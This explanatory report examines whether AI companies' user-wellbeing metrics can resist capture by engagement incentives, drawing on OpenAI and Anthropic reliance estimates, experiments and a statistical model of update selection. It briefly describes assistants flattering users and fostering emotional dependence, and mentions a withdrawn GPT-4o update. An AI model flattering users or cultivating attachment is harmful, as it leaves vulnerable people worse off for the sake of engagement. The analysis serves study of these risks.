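# Whether user-wellbeing metrics at AI companies resist capture by engagement incentives

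## Wellbeing metrics and how they are captured

A wellbeing metric is meant to show whether using a product is good or bad for the user, regardless of the effect on usage. Companies that run AI assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, have begun to keep these metrics, mainly to find out how many people depend on an assistant in ways that harm them. They also keep engagement metrics, which record how much or how often people use a product, such as daily active users, time spent, and the share of users who return. Social media companies kept both kinds before them. The two can rise together, since people tend to return to things that help them, but a change can also bring more people back while leaving some of them worse off. The company then has to decide which metric to follow. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 1 billion, so a harm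 to one user in a thousand would affect more than a million people.

A company can count logins exactly but cannot directly measure whether its users are better off, so it relies on a measurable proxy, such as survey answers or the number of conversations in which users write that they have nobody else to talk to. The choice of proxy matters because "overreliance", the usual name for depending on an AI system more than its quality or the user's own interests justify, covers two different problems. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) distinguishes reliance, which concerns whether a person rightly accepts or rejects the system's output on a given task, from problematic use, which concerns whether the person can regulate their engagement at all. A test of how well people catch the assistant's errors would miss someone who checks every answer but cannot stop chatting. "Emotional reliance",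 OpenAI's term for unhealthy emotional dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT, is closer to the second problem.

### A change that raises both numbers

In this invented example, a company changes its assistant so that it ends evening conversations by asking about something personal the user has mentioned and promising to ask again tomorrow. The company runs an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares the results. For four weeks, half a million people get the new version and half a million keep the old one. On a given day, 41.2% of people with the new version return, compared with 40% of those with the old one. The share whose conversations show signs of dependence is 0.26% with the new version and 0.20% with the old. If the company has 100 million users, the change would bring back 1.2 million more people a day, and about 60,000 more people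 would show signs of dependence.

The company still needs a rule for deciding what to do with the experiment's results. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes the rule used by the music service Spotify. It distinguishes success metrics, which the company wants to improve, from guardrail metrics, which it will not let worsen beyond a set limit. Spotify recommends releasing a change if at least one success metric improves and every guardrail metric stays within its limit. If the invented company treats daily return as its success metric and dependence as a guardrail with a limit of 0.02 percentage points, the new habit does not qualify for release.

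How a company tests a guardrail matters as much as where it sets the limit. Spotify's guardrail test starts from the assumption that a change worsens the metric by at least the limit, and the data must overturn that assumption before release. Spotify also runs a weaker check, called a deterioration test, which starts from the assumption that the change does no damage and raises an alarm only if the data overturn it. Suppose the invented experiment had only 20,000 people in each group, and dependence appeared in 40 people on the old version and 52 on the new. Chance alone would produce an increase at least that large about one time in ten, so the deterioration test raises no alarm. The guardrail test still blocks the release, because 20,000 people per group are too few to show that the harm is small. Serious dependence is rare, so a company that tests only for significant deterioration will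 often find none because its experiment is too small to detect it.

A guardrail doesn't have to protect anyone's welfare, either. In Schultzberg and colleagues' example, the success metric is minutes of music played and the guardrail is minutes of podcasts played, both of which measure engagement.

A launch gate is a test that a change must pass before release, but at many companies missing a guardrail threshold only prompts a discussion. *AgentX* (2026) describes an automated system that proposes, codes and tests changes to a large recommender system, and calls its guardrail thresholds "attention signals, not absolute blocks". Severe deterioration blocks a change outright. Moderate deterioration sends it to human review, where it can still go ahead if its benefit is large enough. The system also combines several business objectives into one "lifetime-value" score, so a fall in one indicator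 does not automatically veto a change. The paper's reason is that online data are noisy and hard limits on every metric would reject good changes. That is a sound argument against hard limits, but lifetime value is poorly suited to weighing dependence, because a user who cannot stay away may well score higher on it.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is commonly stated as the claim that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) traces the law to the economist Charles Goodhart. In 1975 Goodhart was responding to central banks that had adopted monetary metrics as targets, after which the link between those metrics and inflation mostly broke down. A number can track something people care about until they try to change the number itself, because they then find ways to change it without changing what it tracks.

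The harm from pushing a metric too far depends on the gap between the metric and the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the metric too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the gap's distribution, that is, on how common very large gaps are. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the simplifying assumption that the gap is independent of the goal. They find that dependence between the two doesn't change the kind of effect when both have light tails, but they construct a case with a heavy-tailed gap in which over-optimisation occurs.

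At the invented company, the goal is usefulness, the measure is daily return, and the gap is everything else that brings people back, such as habit or loneliness. The gap may be small for most users. But if it is enormous for a few, a company that keeps picking the version with the best return score will drift toward versions that bring those few back for reasons other than usefulness. Whether some users of assistants have such a large gap is an empirical question.

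Wellbeing metrics, like other metrics, can become less accurate when teams are rewarded for improving them. For example, a team rewarded for lowering the count of dependent conversations can train the assistant to avoid the phrases that the counting software looks for. This may happen by accident and may help nobody. Capture is the narrower case in which a wellbeing metric comes to serve growth.

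### Five forms of capture

Capture can take at least five forms, here with examples from the same invented company.

- The company redefines the metric as a kind of engagement. It replaces its dependence score with "meaningful return", the share of users who come back and rate the chat highly.
- The company lets growth outweigh the metric at launch. Reviewers see dependence over the limit and release the new habit anyway, because no other test that year raised return so much.
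- The company explains a bad score away. Analysts put the rise in dependence down to exam season and repeat the test until the rise disappears.
- The company answers a bad score with features that few people use. It adds a "balance" page four menus deep, and 0.3% of users open it.
- The company withholds the results. It publishes the dependence score every quarter until the quarter in which it worsens.

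Redefinition is hard to spot because the new metric may sound better than the old one. Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" sounded like a measure of welfare but was calculated from comments, shares and reactions. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks, but does track whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, and treats a return as evidence that ChatGPT was useful. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that a company spokesperson repeated the point to The New York Times; the company called its aim "healthy engagement". Return visits are a fair sign of usefulness for most people, but not in the invented example, where the habit increases them partly by making people dependent. OpenAI also estimates emotional reliance separately, so its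 statement alone does not establish capture. It would become capture if OpenAI began using return visits in place of that estimate.

Explaining away bad scores is even harder to judge, because some really are noise. One check is whether the analysts would have repeated the test if the result had been surprisingly good. The philosopher Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, offers another criterion. Lange sorts the signals that developers use into three kinds: those that track benefit to the user, those that track satisfaction, and engagement metrics tied to retention or revenue. Satisfaction is an imperfect proxy for benefit, and relying on it is at first a question of competence. It becomes a question of loyalty once the company knows that the proxy fails and leaves it uncorrected because correction would reduce engagement. The criterion is a good one, but applying it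 requires knowing what the company knew, which outsiders seldom learn without documents.

### Signs that a metric resists capture

The first of four signs in a metric's favour is that its definition stays fixed, or that the company changes it only openly and keeps the old series running alongside the new one. Some changes are improvements, so a company deserves no credit for never revising a poor proxy.

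Another safeguard is a threshold set in advance. Schultzberg and colleagues argue that a company that has not specified which results lead to release cannot properly control the risk of a wrong decision, and that its teams may hold themselves to different standards. If a company chooses the limit after seeing the results, it can always choose one that the product passes. The limit should also apply to the outcome. The invented company could keep a promise to build a "balance" page even if nobody opened the page, but it could keep a promise to bring dependence back below 0.22% only if dependence fell.

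The third and probably most telling sign is that the company has stopped or changed at least one launch even though doing so hurt growth. A metric that has never led the company to give anything up may be working perfectly at a company that builds nothing harmful, or it may have no influence on decisions, and outsiders can't tell which. A retreat after public complaints, such as OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025, is weaker evidence because the bad publicity already gives the company a business reason to retreat.

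Last, outsiders should be able to check the results. When OpenAI extended its test of advertising in ChatGPT in March 2026, it cited "no impact on consumer trust metrics" among the encouraging early results. That statement may well be true, but it doesn't include a specific metric or value, so readers can't confirm it or notice if OpenAI later changes how it defines the metrics.

### How far the comparison with social platforms goes

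Platforms faced the same conflict earlier, and lawsuits and leaks have since made much of their record public. AI companies use closely related experimental methods. Vijaye Raji spent a decade at Facebook. *Statsig raises $100 million at $1.1 billion valuation* (Weiss and Garfinkle, 2025) describes how Facebook would check whether a tweak to the timeline raised engagement among some users before giving it to billions. Raji left and founded Statsig to sell other companies the kind of testing tools Facebook had built for itself, and OpenAI became a customer. OpenAI later announced in *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025) that it was buying the firm and putting Raji in charge of product engineering for ChatGPT.

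The pressure for daily users is also similar. OpenAI has advertised all-time highs in daily and weekly active users, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe an October 2025 memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Many of the people are the same, too. Using LinkedIn profiles, The Information's *OpenAI Readies Itself for Its Facebook Era* counted about 630 former employees of Meta, Facebook's parent company, at OpenAI in 2025, roughly a fifth of the staff. The most senior was Fidji Simo, a former head of Facebook who ran OpenAI's applications business until she moved to a part-time advisory role in July 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI's number two job*). At her first all-hands meeting, Simo told staff that she had no interest in redoing her time at Meta. People who watched a wellbeing metric fail won't necessarily repeat the failure, and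 some may be the best placed to prevent it. But the shared tools and staff do show that an AI company can run the same experiments and face the same temptation when the results arrive.

OpenAI's business model differs from Meta's, though less than it did. Meta draws about 98% of its revenue from advertising, according to a column in Advisor Perspectives (2026). OpenAI has earned most of its revenue from subscriptions and business customers, and it argues that a subscriber stays only if ChatGPT helps. In October 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ads "somewhat fundamentally misalign a user's incentives" with those of the company (Tubefilter, 2026). ChatGPT has carried ads since February 2026. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that ads reached that rate after a holiday shopping spike, and gives projected total revenue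 of about $35 billion for the year. A peak rate isn't directly comparable with a full year's revenue, but even at that rate ads would bring in less than a tenth of the total. OpenAI has pledged not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, but the Advisor Perspectives column expresses doubt that the pledge can last.

Each reply also requires computing power that the company must pay for, whereas a platform can show one more post for almost nothing. Under a flat subscription, a user who talks for five hours a night is expensive, so an assistant company has some reason to prefer frequent short visits to long ones. That would fit a policy of rejecting time spent as a goal while tracking whether users return. Ads weaken this incentive because a longer conversation leaves room for more of them, and The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* describes ad revenue as a way to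 help cover OpenAI's AI costs.

The last difference is in what the company can know. A platform has to infer much of a user's state from clicks and viewing time, while people tell an assistant in words that they are lonely or have stopped sleeping. Lange points out that a drift over months, which is hard for a user to notice one exchange at a time, can be plain in the developer's aggregate data. An AI company therefore has less excuse than a platform for not knowing how its users are doing, but it may still not look. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud and foreign influence operations in early 2025, but not yet for self-harm or distress. The company began searching for suicide and self-harm later that year. Lange concedes that such searches also give a company more power over the people it watches. Outsiders cannot read the conversations,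 so they have to trust the company's count of these cases.

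## How AI companies measure reliance and wellbeing

OpenAI and Anthropic have published estimates of how often people rely on their assistants in unhealthy ways. Some describe what the model writes and others what users write, and a company can compute both kinds from conversations it already has. To learn how users' lives are going, it usually has to ask them, which takes longer.

### OpenAI's count of attached users

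OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a five-step method. Staff define the possible harms, start measuring them, ask outside experts to review the definitions, change the model and measure again. The definitions are in a "taxonomy", a guide to what a sensitive conversation looks like and how the model should and should not reply. The taxonomy for emotional reliance separates healthy engagement from concerning patterns, such as an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of the user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Heavy use alone does not count as concerning. That seems right, but it makes the count depend on what users mention, so someone who has stopped seeing friends and never says so would be hard to detect.

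More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped OpenAI by writing ideal replies, rating the replies of different models and commenting on the approach. They agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI calls fair. That is better than the 50% expected from coin tosses but well short of consensus. An automatic grader is subject to the same uncertainty because there is no firmer standard to check it against.

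In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users and 0.03% of messages showed signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) notes that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so the estimate amounts to about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These groups overlap, so the percentages can't be added together.

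The message figure is compatible with the user figure, though it is much smaller. If attached users each sent as many messages as other users, one in five of their messages would show signs of attachment. If they sent five times as many, about one in 25 would. Most of an attached user's messages may be ordinary, and a company that counted only messages would make the problem look smaller than one that counted users.

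A weekly figure also leaves out how long the attachment lasts. With 1.2 million people appearing each week, the total over a year would be between 1.2 million, if they were always the same people, and about 62 million, if they were different people every week. It matters whether ChatGPT has a small group of users in lasting trouble or a much larger group who each have a bad week.

### Why rare events are hard to count

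Attachment at this level is so rare that even a good detector will mostly flag the wrong people. For example, among a million users, of whom 0.15% are truly attached, a detector might catch 90% of the attached users (its sensitivity) and clear 99.5% of the others (its specificity). These error rates are invented.

| | Attached | Not attached | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 4,993 | 6,343 |
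| Not flagged | 150 | 993,507 | 993,657 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 6,343 flags, or about 21%, are correct. A company that counted every flag as correct would report a rate of 0.63%, more than four times the true rate.

If the company knows the detector's error rates, it can correct for this by subtracting the false flags it expects and scaling up for the cases it expects to have missed. But the result is very sensitive to errors in those rates. If the specificity were 99.5% and the company believed it was 99.4%, it would expect about a thousand more false flags and conclude that only 0.04% of users were attached, which is three-quarters too low. Specificity is also hard to measure that precisely. Hand-checking 10,000 users who are not attached would still leave a margin of error of about 0.14 percentage points either way.

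In a footnote, OpenAI compares its detector to a medical test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It also warns that its estimates may change materially as its definitions and methods develop. OpenAI did not publish the detector's error rates with the estimates, so readers can't tell how far its 0.15% estimate might be from the true figure.

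This matters for capture because a small change to the detector can look like progress. In the illustration, raising the specificity from 99.5% to 99.7% would cut flags by almost a third without any change in the users. Outsiders could tell that the drop came from the detector only if the company continued the old data series.

### Tests before release

Because the events are rare, OpenAI also tests its models on difficult conversations before release. A system card is a company's report on its safety tests of a model, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains how these tests are scored. The model replies to each conversation, and a second language model grades the reply. The main metric, "not_unsafe", is the share of replies that contain nothing OpenAI's policies disallow, so a dull or useless reply can still pass.

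OpenAI built the test sets around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it says the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Hard cases make small improvements easier to see, but a new model would probably score higher on cases chosen this way even if it were no better overall. This may account for some of the rise in the emotional reliance score, from 0.507 for the August 2025 model to 0.976 for the October one.

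OpenAI had other evidence that the October model was better. It estimated that replies in live traffic that fell short of the emotional reliance taxonomy became about 80% less common than with the August version of GPT-5. Failures on the automatic test fell by about 95% from the same baseline. Clinicians who compared replies to difficult conversations found the smallest improvement, judging 42% fewer of the new model's replies undesirable than GPT-4o's. This doesn't contradict the other two results, because the clinicians were comparing the new model with an older one.

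A test of single replies can miss attachment that builds over many exchanges. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) describes a newer version in which a simulated user holds a long conversation with the model and adapts to its replies. The standard test grades only the model's last reply, whereas this one grades every reply and reports the share that comply with policy. The newer test is more realistic, but if each conversation contains 25 replies, a score of 98% could still mean that half of all conversations include a reply that violates policy.

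OpenAI says that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable, because its policies, graders and test sets keep changing. Each card compares the new model with a recent one on the same test, which is useful for judging a single release but does not let outsiders track scores over several years.

### The OpenAI and MIT studies

OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) summarises two studies by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. One examined ordinary use of ChatGPT, and the other was a randomised trial.

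*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) examined ordinary use by running automatic classifiers over more than 3 million conversations. Broad classifiers detected themes such as loneliness and possible dependence. When one fired, narrower classifiers checked for specific cues, such as the assistant calling the user by a pet name. The researchers concentrated on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud, and compared some of its heaviest users with a random sample. They then studied about 6,000 of the heavy users more closely. Most of them set off most classifiers rarely or never. The classifiers fired regularly for the top tenth, and in more than half of all conversations for a few people, whom an average across all users would have hidden.

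The researchers also collected 4,076 survey responses, 1,743 from heavy users and the rest from a random sample. The two groups gave broadly similar answers, and only a minority of either considered ChatGPT a friend. For around 400 people, Phang and colleagues could compare the survey answers with the classifier results. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend tended to trigger the broad classifiers more often, which is some evidence that the classifiers detect something real. But the survey was voluntary and appeared only on the website, even though voice mode had started on phones, so it may have missed many of the users it was meant to study.

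*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports the trial in full. Participants used a ChatGPT account for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. The table gives the regression coefficients, in points on each scale.

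| Outcome | Scale | More daily time | Engaging voice compared with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | +0.03 | −0.03 |
| Socialising with people | 0 to 5 | −0.05 | +0.03 (not significant) |
| Emotional dependence | 1 to 5 | +0.10 | −0.11 |
| Problematic use | 1 to 5 | +0.04 | −0.04 |

People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and saw less of other people. The effects are small, and the extra time may not have caused them. The researchers assigned the voice and the topic but not the amount of use, so people who were becoming lonelier may have talked to the chatbot more.

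The voice results are stronger in one respect, because they come from random assignment. However, the comparison controls for daily time spent, and people with the engaging voice talked for longer than people using text, 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4. If a pleasant voice harms people by keeping them talking, controlling for time removes that harm from the result. In another analysis, Fang and colleagues let the effect of voice vary with time, and the advantages of voice faded as daily use rose.

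The trial has other limits. Phang and colleagues report that 2,539 people joined and 981 finished, so the results describe only the 39% who stayed. Loneliness fell slightly across the whole trial, but because every group used a chatbot, Fang and colleagues could not rule out holidays or the season as the reason. The average participant used ChatGPT for 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the required minimum, and the heaviest user averaged under half an hour. The trial therefore provides almost no evidence about people who talk to an assistant for hours every night, the group most likely to appear in OpenAI's 0.15%.

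### Anthropic's analysis of Claude conversations

Sharma and colleagues, a team from Anthropic and two other institutions, analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. They mainly studied what they call disempowerment, where a conversation could lead users to form false beliefs or to hand moral judgements and personal decisions to the assistant. They also rated conditions that might make this more likely, including attachment to the assistant and dependence on it. A smaller Claude model filtered out conversations of little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. Their example of severe attachment is a user who writes "I don't know who I am without you".

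Each severe category appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. The most common severe form of disempowerment, a potentially distorted view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. About 1 in 300 conversations showed severe vulnerability, such as a user in acute crisis.

These percentages can't be compared with OpenAI's 0.15%, because they are shares of conversations and OpenAI's figure is a share of users. Privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to single transcripts, so they could identify a user who says in one conversation that life is impossible without Claude, but not one who opens forty unremarkable conversations a day and makes no decision without consulting it.

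The checks on the ratings were also rather lenient. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels. A grader that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe", the rating that matters most here. The initial filter also missed about a tenth of the conversations it should have let through.

Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for disempowerment in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. If Claude attracted many more programmers, the overall rate would fall, and a company that published only that rate could report steady improvement even though nobody was better off.

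The researchers also looked at conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, and found that the potential for disempowerment seemed to rise. They could not establish why, but the kinds of people giving feedback may have changed. Publishing this result counts in Anthropic's favour, because a company that withheld awkward results would probably not have published it.

### An effect that leaves no trace in a transcript

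The methods above look for conversations that seem emotional or troubling, or for people who say they are struggling. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, tested whether ordinary, practical use has effects too. They recruited 625 people in the United States who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for fourteen days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of common assistants and checked each person's ChatGPT history for messages sent from other devices.

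About 84% of these people said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations were relationships or personal reflection.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group, a small effect. The fourteen-day group also met people in person more often and felt better supported. Two weeks after the experiment, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Time spent working did not differ noticeably. Some participants wrote that they had asked relatives for recipes or talked ideas over with colleagues instead of asking an assistant.

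A transcript classifier would have no reason to flag a request for a recipe, because the user is calm and the answer is correct. If there is any harm, it is that the user would otherwise have phoned someone to ask. Improving the classifier would not reveal this, because the missing call does not appear in the transcript.

The experiment has weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and people who have just given up AI for a fortnight may expect to feel more sociable. All participants had agreed in advance to abstain for $40 a week, which probably excluded those who depended on AI most. About 86% of the fourteen-day group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group, although Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates after adjusting for the difference. They found no significant effect on people's emotional state or on broader measures of wellbeing, so the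 experiment does not show that ChatGPT makes people worse off overall. It does give fairly good evidence of one modest social harm, spread across ordinary users, that would not show up in a count of severely attached people.

Daily time with AI made no difference to how much people benefited from the break, but those who had held a ChatGPT account for longer saw larger falls in loneliness. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), a study of about 2,000 Claude users, similarly found that wellbeing tended to correlate more closely with how people approached AI than with how much they used Claude. The causation may run the other way, since people who are already doing well may find it easier to use AI deliberately. Still, the finding is another reason to doubt that hours of use could serve as a proxy for harm, except perhaps at the extremes that worried Phang and colleagues.

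### Whether dependence scales measure dependence

Asking people directly also has problems, because different questions about dependence can give conflicting results. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 people aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. Of these, 74 agreed that they were dependent on AI. Yet on average, those 74 disagreed with the statements in existing dependence scales, including the two that the OpenAI and MIT trial used to measure emotional dependence and problematic use. Their median answer to "I think I am emotionally dependent on AI chatbots" was the lowest possible, the same as among people who did not consider themselves dependent.

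The participants instead described reaching for a chatbot first in almost any situation, using it to save effort, and handing over schoolwork or decisions. Several felt their own abilities were weakening as a result. Only five of the 74 reported using chatbots for companionship. A student who can no longer start an essay without a chatbot will probably score low on a scale that measures distress at being separated from it.

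The scales put people in roughly the right order, since answers to several of the statements rose with self-reported dependence, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.50. People also use the word "dependent" loosely, and a clinical scale ought to be harder to satisfy than a casual description. But Milton and colleagues show that a low average score doesn't necessarily mean that few people are dependent in any sense that matters to them. That applies to the OpenAI and MIT trial, where average emotional dependence was 1.45 on a scale of 1 to 5 after the first week.

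They also found that people who called themselves dependent typically used chatbots several times a day, compared with several times a week for the others. Session length did not distinguish the two groups. A company that tracked only long sessions would therefore miss someone who asks a quick question thirty times a day.

### Reliance and harm in companion apps

Companion apps offer characters as friends or partners, so reliance on them ought to be easier to find. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. They excluded transcripts that were only role-play, because lines written in character reveal little about the user. Annotators looked for 14 behaviours associated with emotional overreliance and, separately, for signs of harm.

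At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the 114 remaining transcripts, but visible harm appeared in only 10.5%, or about 12 transcripts. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these behaviours do not establish harm by themselves, though certain recurring combinations often accompanied it. Measuring the two separately is better than using a single score for "reliance". If a company counts every affectionate message as a problem, it will mostly count people who are fine, which gives it an easy excuse to dismiss the metric when the number rises. Harm is harder to count, though, because the annotators could see only the harm that people mentioned to the chatbot.

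Comparing the 63.2% figure with OpenAI's 0.15% doesn't show how much worse companion apps are, because the donors were companion users who had volunteered. One transcript could also cover months of conversation, and a single instance of a behaviour was enough to count it. Definitions make a large difference even within one product. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) relays a New York Times report of a document that classes about 15% of ChatGPT conversations as requests for life advice. An earlier analysis, which Zhao and colleagues cite, found relationships or personal reflection in 1.9% of messages.

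### Model behaviour, user behaviour and outcomes

An older way to measure reliance on practical tasks is to ask people for an answer, show them the AI's answer and record whether they change their minds. One common measure, the weight of advice, is the fraction of the gap between the two answers that a person moves toward the AI's. Someone who first guesses 100, sees the AI's estimate of 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of 0.5. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that such measures break down for chatbots. A person who works through a decision over thirty messages has no clear first answer, and a question such as whether to leave a partner has no correct one.

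Ibrahim and colleagues would judge reliance by its results, such as whether people achieved their goal and whether their wellbeing held up. They define overreliance as relying on the model and failing to get the desired outcome. This measures what people care about, but it also counts bad luck as overreliance, as when someone follows sensible advice and still doesn't get the job. Only a comparison with similar people who went without the advice can separate overreliance from bad luck, which is why experiments such as the deactivation study are useful.

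If a user writes at midnight that ChatGPT is better company than people, and the assistant replies kindly and suggests calling a friend, the reply passes the "not_unsafe" test, which measures the model's behaviour. OpenAI's detector may flag the user, because it measures what users write. Neither measure records whether the user calls the friend. The company could train the model until every reply passed, and the user might still write every midnight. The user might also stop confessing loneliness after learning that it brings a short lecture, which would lower the count of attached users even if they were still attached.

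Outcome studies can catch this, but they need many people. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one on loneliness, a simple comparison of two groups needs about 1,600 people in each. A study that size is large for a university but very small for a company with a billion users. Time is probably the harder constraint for the company, since it can run an offline evaluation before every release, while the deactivation study followed each participant for more than a month.

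## Why engagement and revenue work against a wellbeing metric

A company with an accurate wellbeing metric still has to choose between versions of its product that also differ in how often they bring people back. If the more engaging versions tend to be slightly worse for users, always choosing the most engaging one will leave users worse off on average, even if nobody at the company wants that. The loss from a single update may be too small to notice, but it accumulates over many updates, and ordinary experiments are bad at detecting it.

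### Choosing the most engaging update

Suppose a company builds ten updates to its assistant, tests them all and releases the one that raises engagement most. In a simple model, the updates' effects on engagement and on wellbeing each follow a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, so an update is as likely to help as to harm. The two effects have a correlation of −0.3, so more engaging updates tend to be somewhat worse for users, though with many exceptions.

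The highest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.54 on average, so the company gains about 1.54 standard deviations of engagement. Multiplying by the correlation gives the average effect on wellbeing, a loss of about 0.46 standard deviations. The company causes this loss unintentionally, since it never looked at wellbeing. It could not detect the problem from one release, because about 32% of the winning updates would happen to improve wellbeing.

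If the company repeats this every month and the effects add up, after a year engagement will have risen by about 18.5 standard deviations and wellbeing fallen by about 5.5. The probability that users are worse off than at the start grows from 68% after one update to 95% after twelve. All these figures depend on the correlation, which is a guess.

| Correlation | Average change in wellbeing, one update | Average change, twelve updates | Chance that users are worse off after twelve |
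|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −0.46 | −5.5 | 95% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| +0.3 | +0.46 | +5.5 | 5% |

If engagement and wellbeing are uncorrelated, wellbeing drifts at random, so a guardrail would still be worth having. If they are positively correlated, pursuing engagement also improves wellbeing, but choosing directly for wellbeing would improve it more than three times as fast.

A standard deviation in this model measures how much updates differ from one another, so a fall of 5.5 could be trivial if updates barely affect wellbeing. When engagement and wellbeing are negatively correlated, a company does more damage as it gets better at generating and testing ideas. Choosing the best of 100 candidates would raise engagement by 2.51 standard deviations per round and lower wellbeing by 0.75. Automated systems such as AgentX, which propose and test changes themselves, make large batches easier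 to test.

The correlation between engagement and wellbeing probably varies with the kind of product change. Faster replies and fewer mistakes should make an assistant both more useful and more popular, whereas flattery may make it more popular but worse for people. Once a company has fixed a product's obvious faults, there may be few easy improvements left, so the correlation could fall as the product matures. A company could check this by comparing how all its past experiments affected engagement and wellbeing.

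The same model can be used to estimate how much a guardrail would reduce engagement growth. Suppose the company could measure wellbeing perfectly and rejected every update that lowered it. On average, it would reject half of its candidates, and the best of the rest would raise engagement by about 0.85 standard deviations instead of 1.54. Wellbeing would rise by about 0.67. Users would do much better, but the company would give up around 45% of its engagement growth in each round, which would be hard for a team with a growth target to accept.

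### Growth is easier to detect than harm

No company can measure wellbeing perfectly, and rare harms are especially hard to see in an A/B test. A common rule of thumb for the number of users needed in each group is

n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/δ²

where p is the starting rate and δ is the change that the company wants to detect. The 16 comes from the usual standards for such tests, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real change.

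The company needs about 38,000 users in each group to detect a rise in the return rate from 60% to 61%. Suppose the same update raises the rate of a harm from 0.15% of users, the share OpenAI estimated for emotional attachment, to 0.165%. Detecting that 10% relative rise takes about 1.1 million users in each group, 28 times as many.

In the smaller experiment, the company should expect about 58 affected users on the old version and 63 on the new one, a gap that chance alone often produces. A guardrail that stops a release only when the data prove harm would catch this update about one time in thirteen. If the company released a similar update every month, the rate would triple within a year, to 0.47%, and each test would probably miss its share of the rise. But if the company had left some users on January's version, it could easily detect the accumulated rise by comparing them with users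 on the current version, with about 5,000 people in each group.

The alternative is to require proof that harm has not risen beyond a limit, as Spotify does with its guardrail metrics. If the limit is a 10% relative rise, an AI company still needs about 1.1 million users in each group to give a harmless update an 80% chance of passing. With too few users, such as 38,000 in each group, this test would block 92% of harmless updates, whereas a test that requires proof of harm would pass more than 90% of harmful ones.

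A company that adopted the stricter test without enlarging its experiments would therefore release almost nothing, and its staff would soon press for a looser limit. An experiment with 38,000 users in each group can reliably rule out only a rise of about half, from 0.15% to 0.23%. ChatGPT has enough users for the larger experiment, whose two groups of 1.1 million would make up about 0.2% of its weekly users. A start-up with half a million users can't run it and would have to track a milder, more common warning sign instead.

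### Rewarding what is easy to measure

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, a 1991 paper by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, examines what happens when an employer rewards only the part of a job that is easy to measure. A stronger reward for one task draws an employee's limited effort away from the others, so if an unmeasured task is valuable enough, the employer may do best with a weak reward or a fixed wage. For example, a school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores may raise scores but make pupils less curious.

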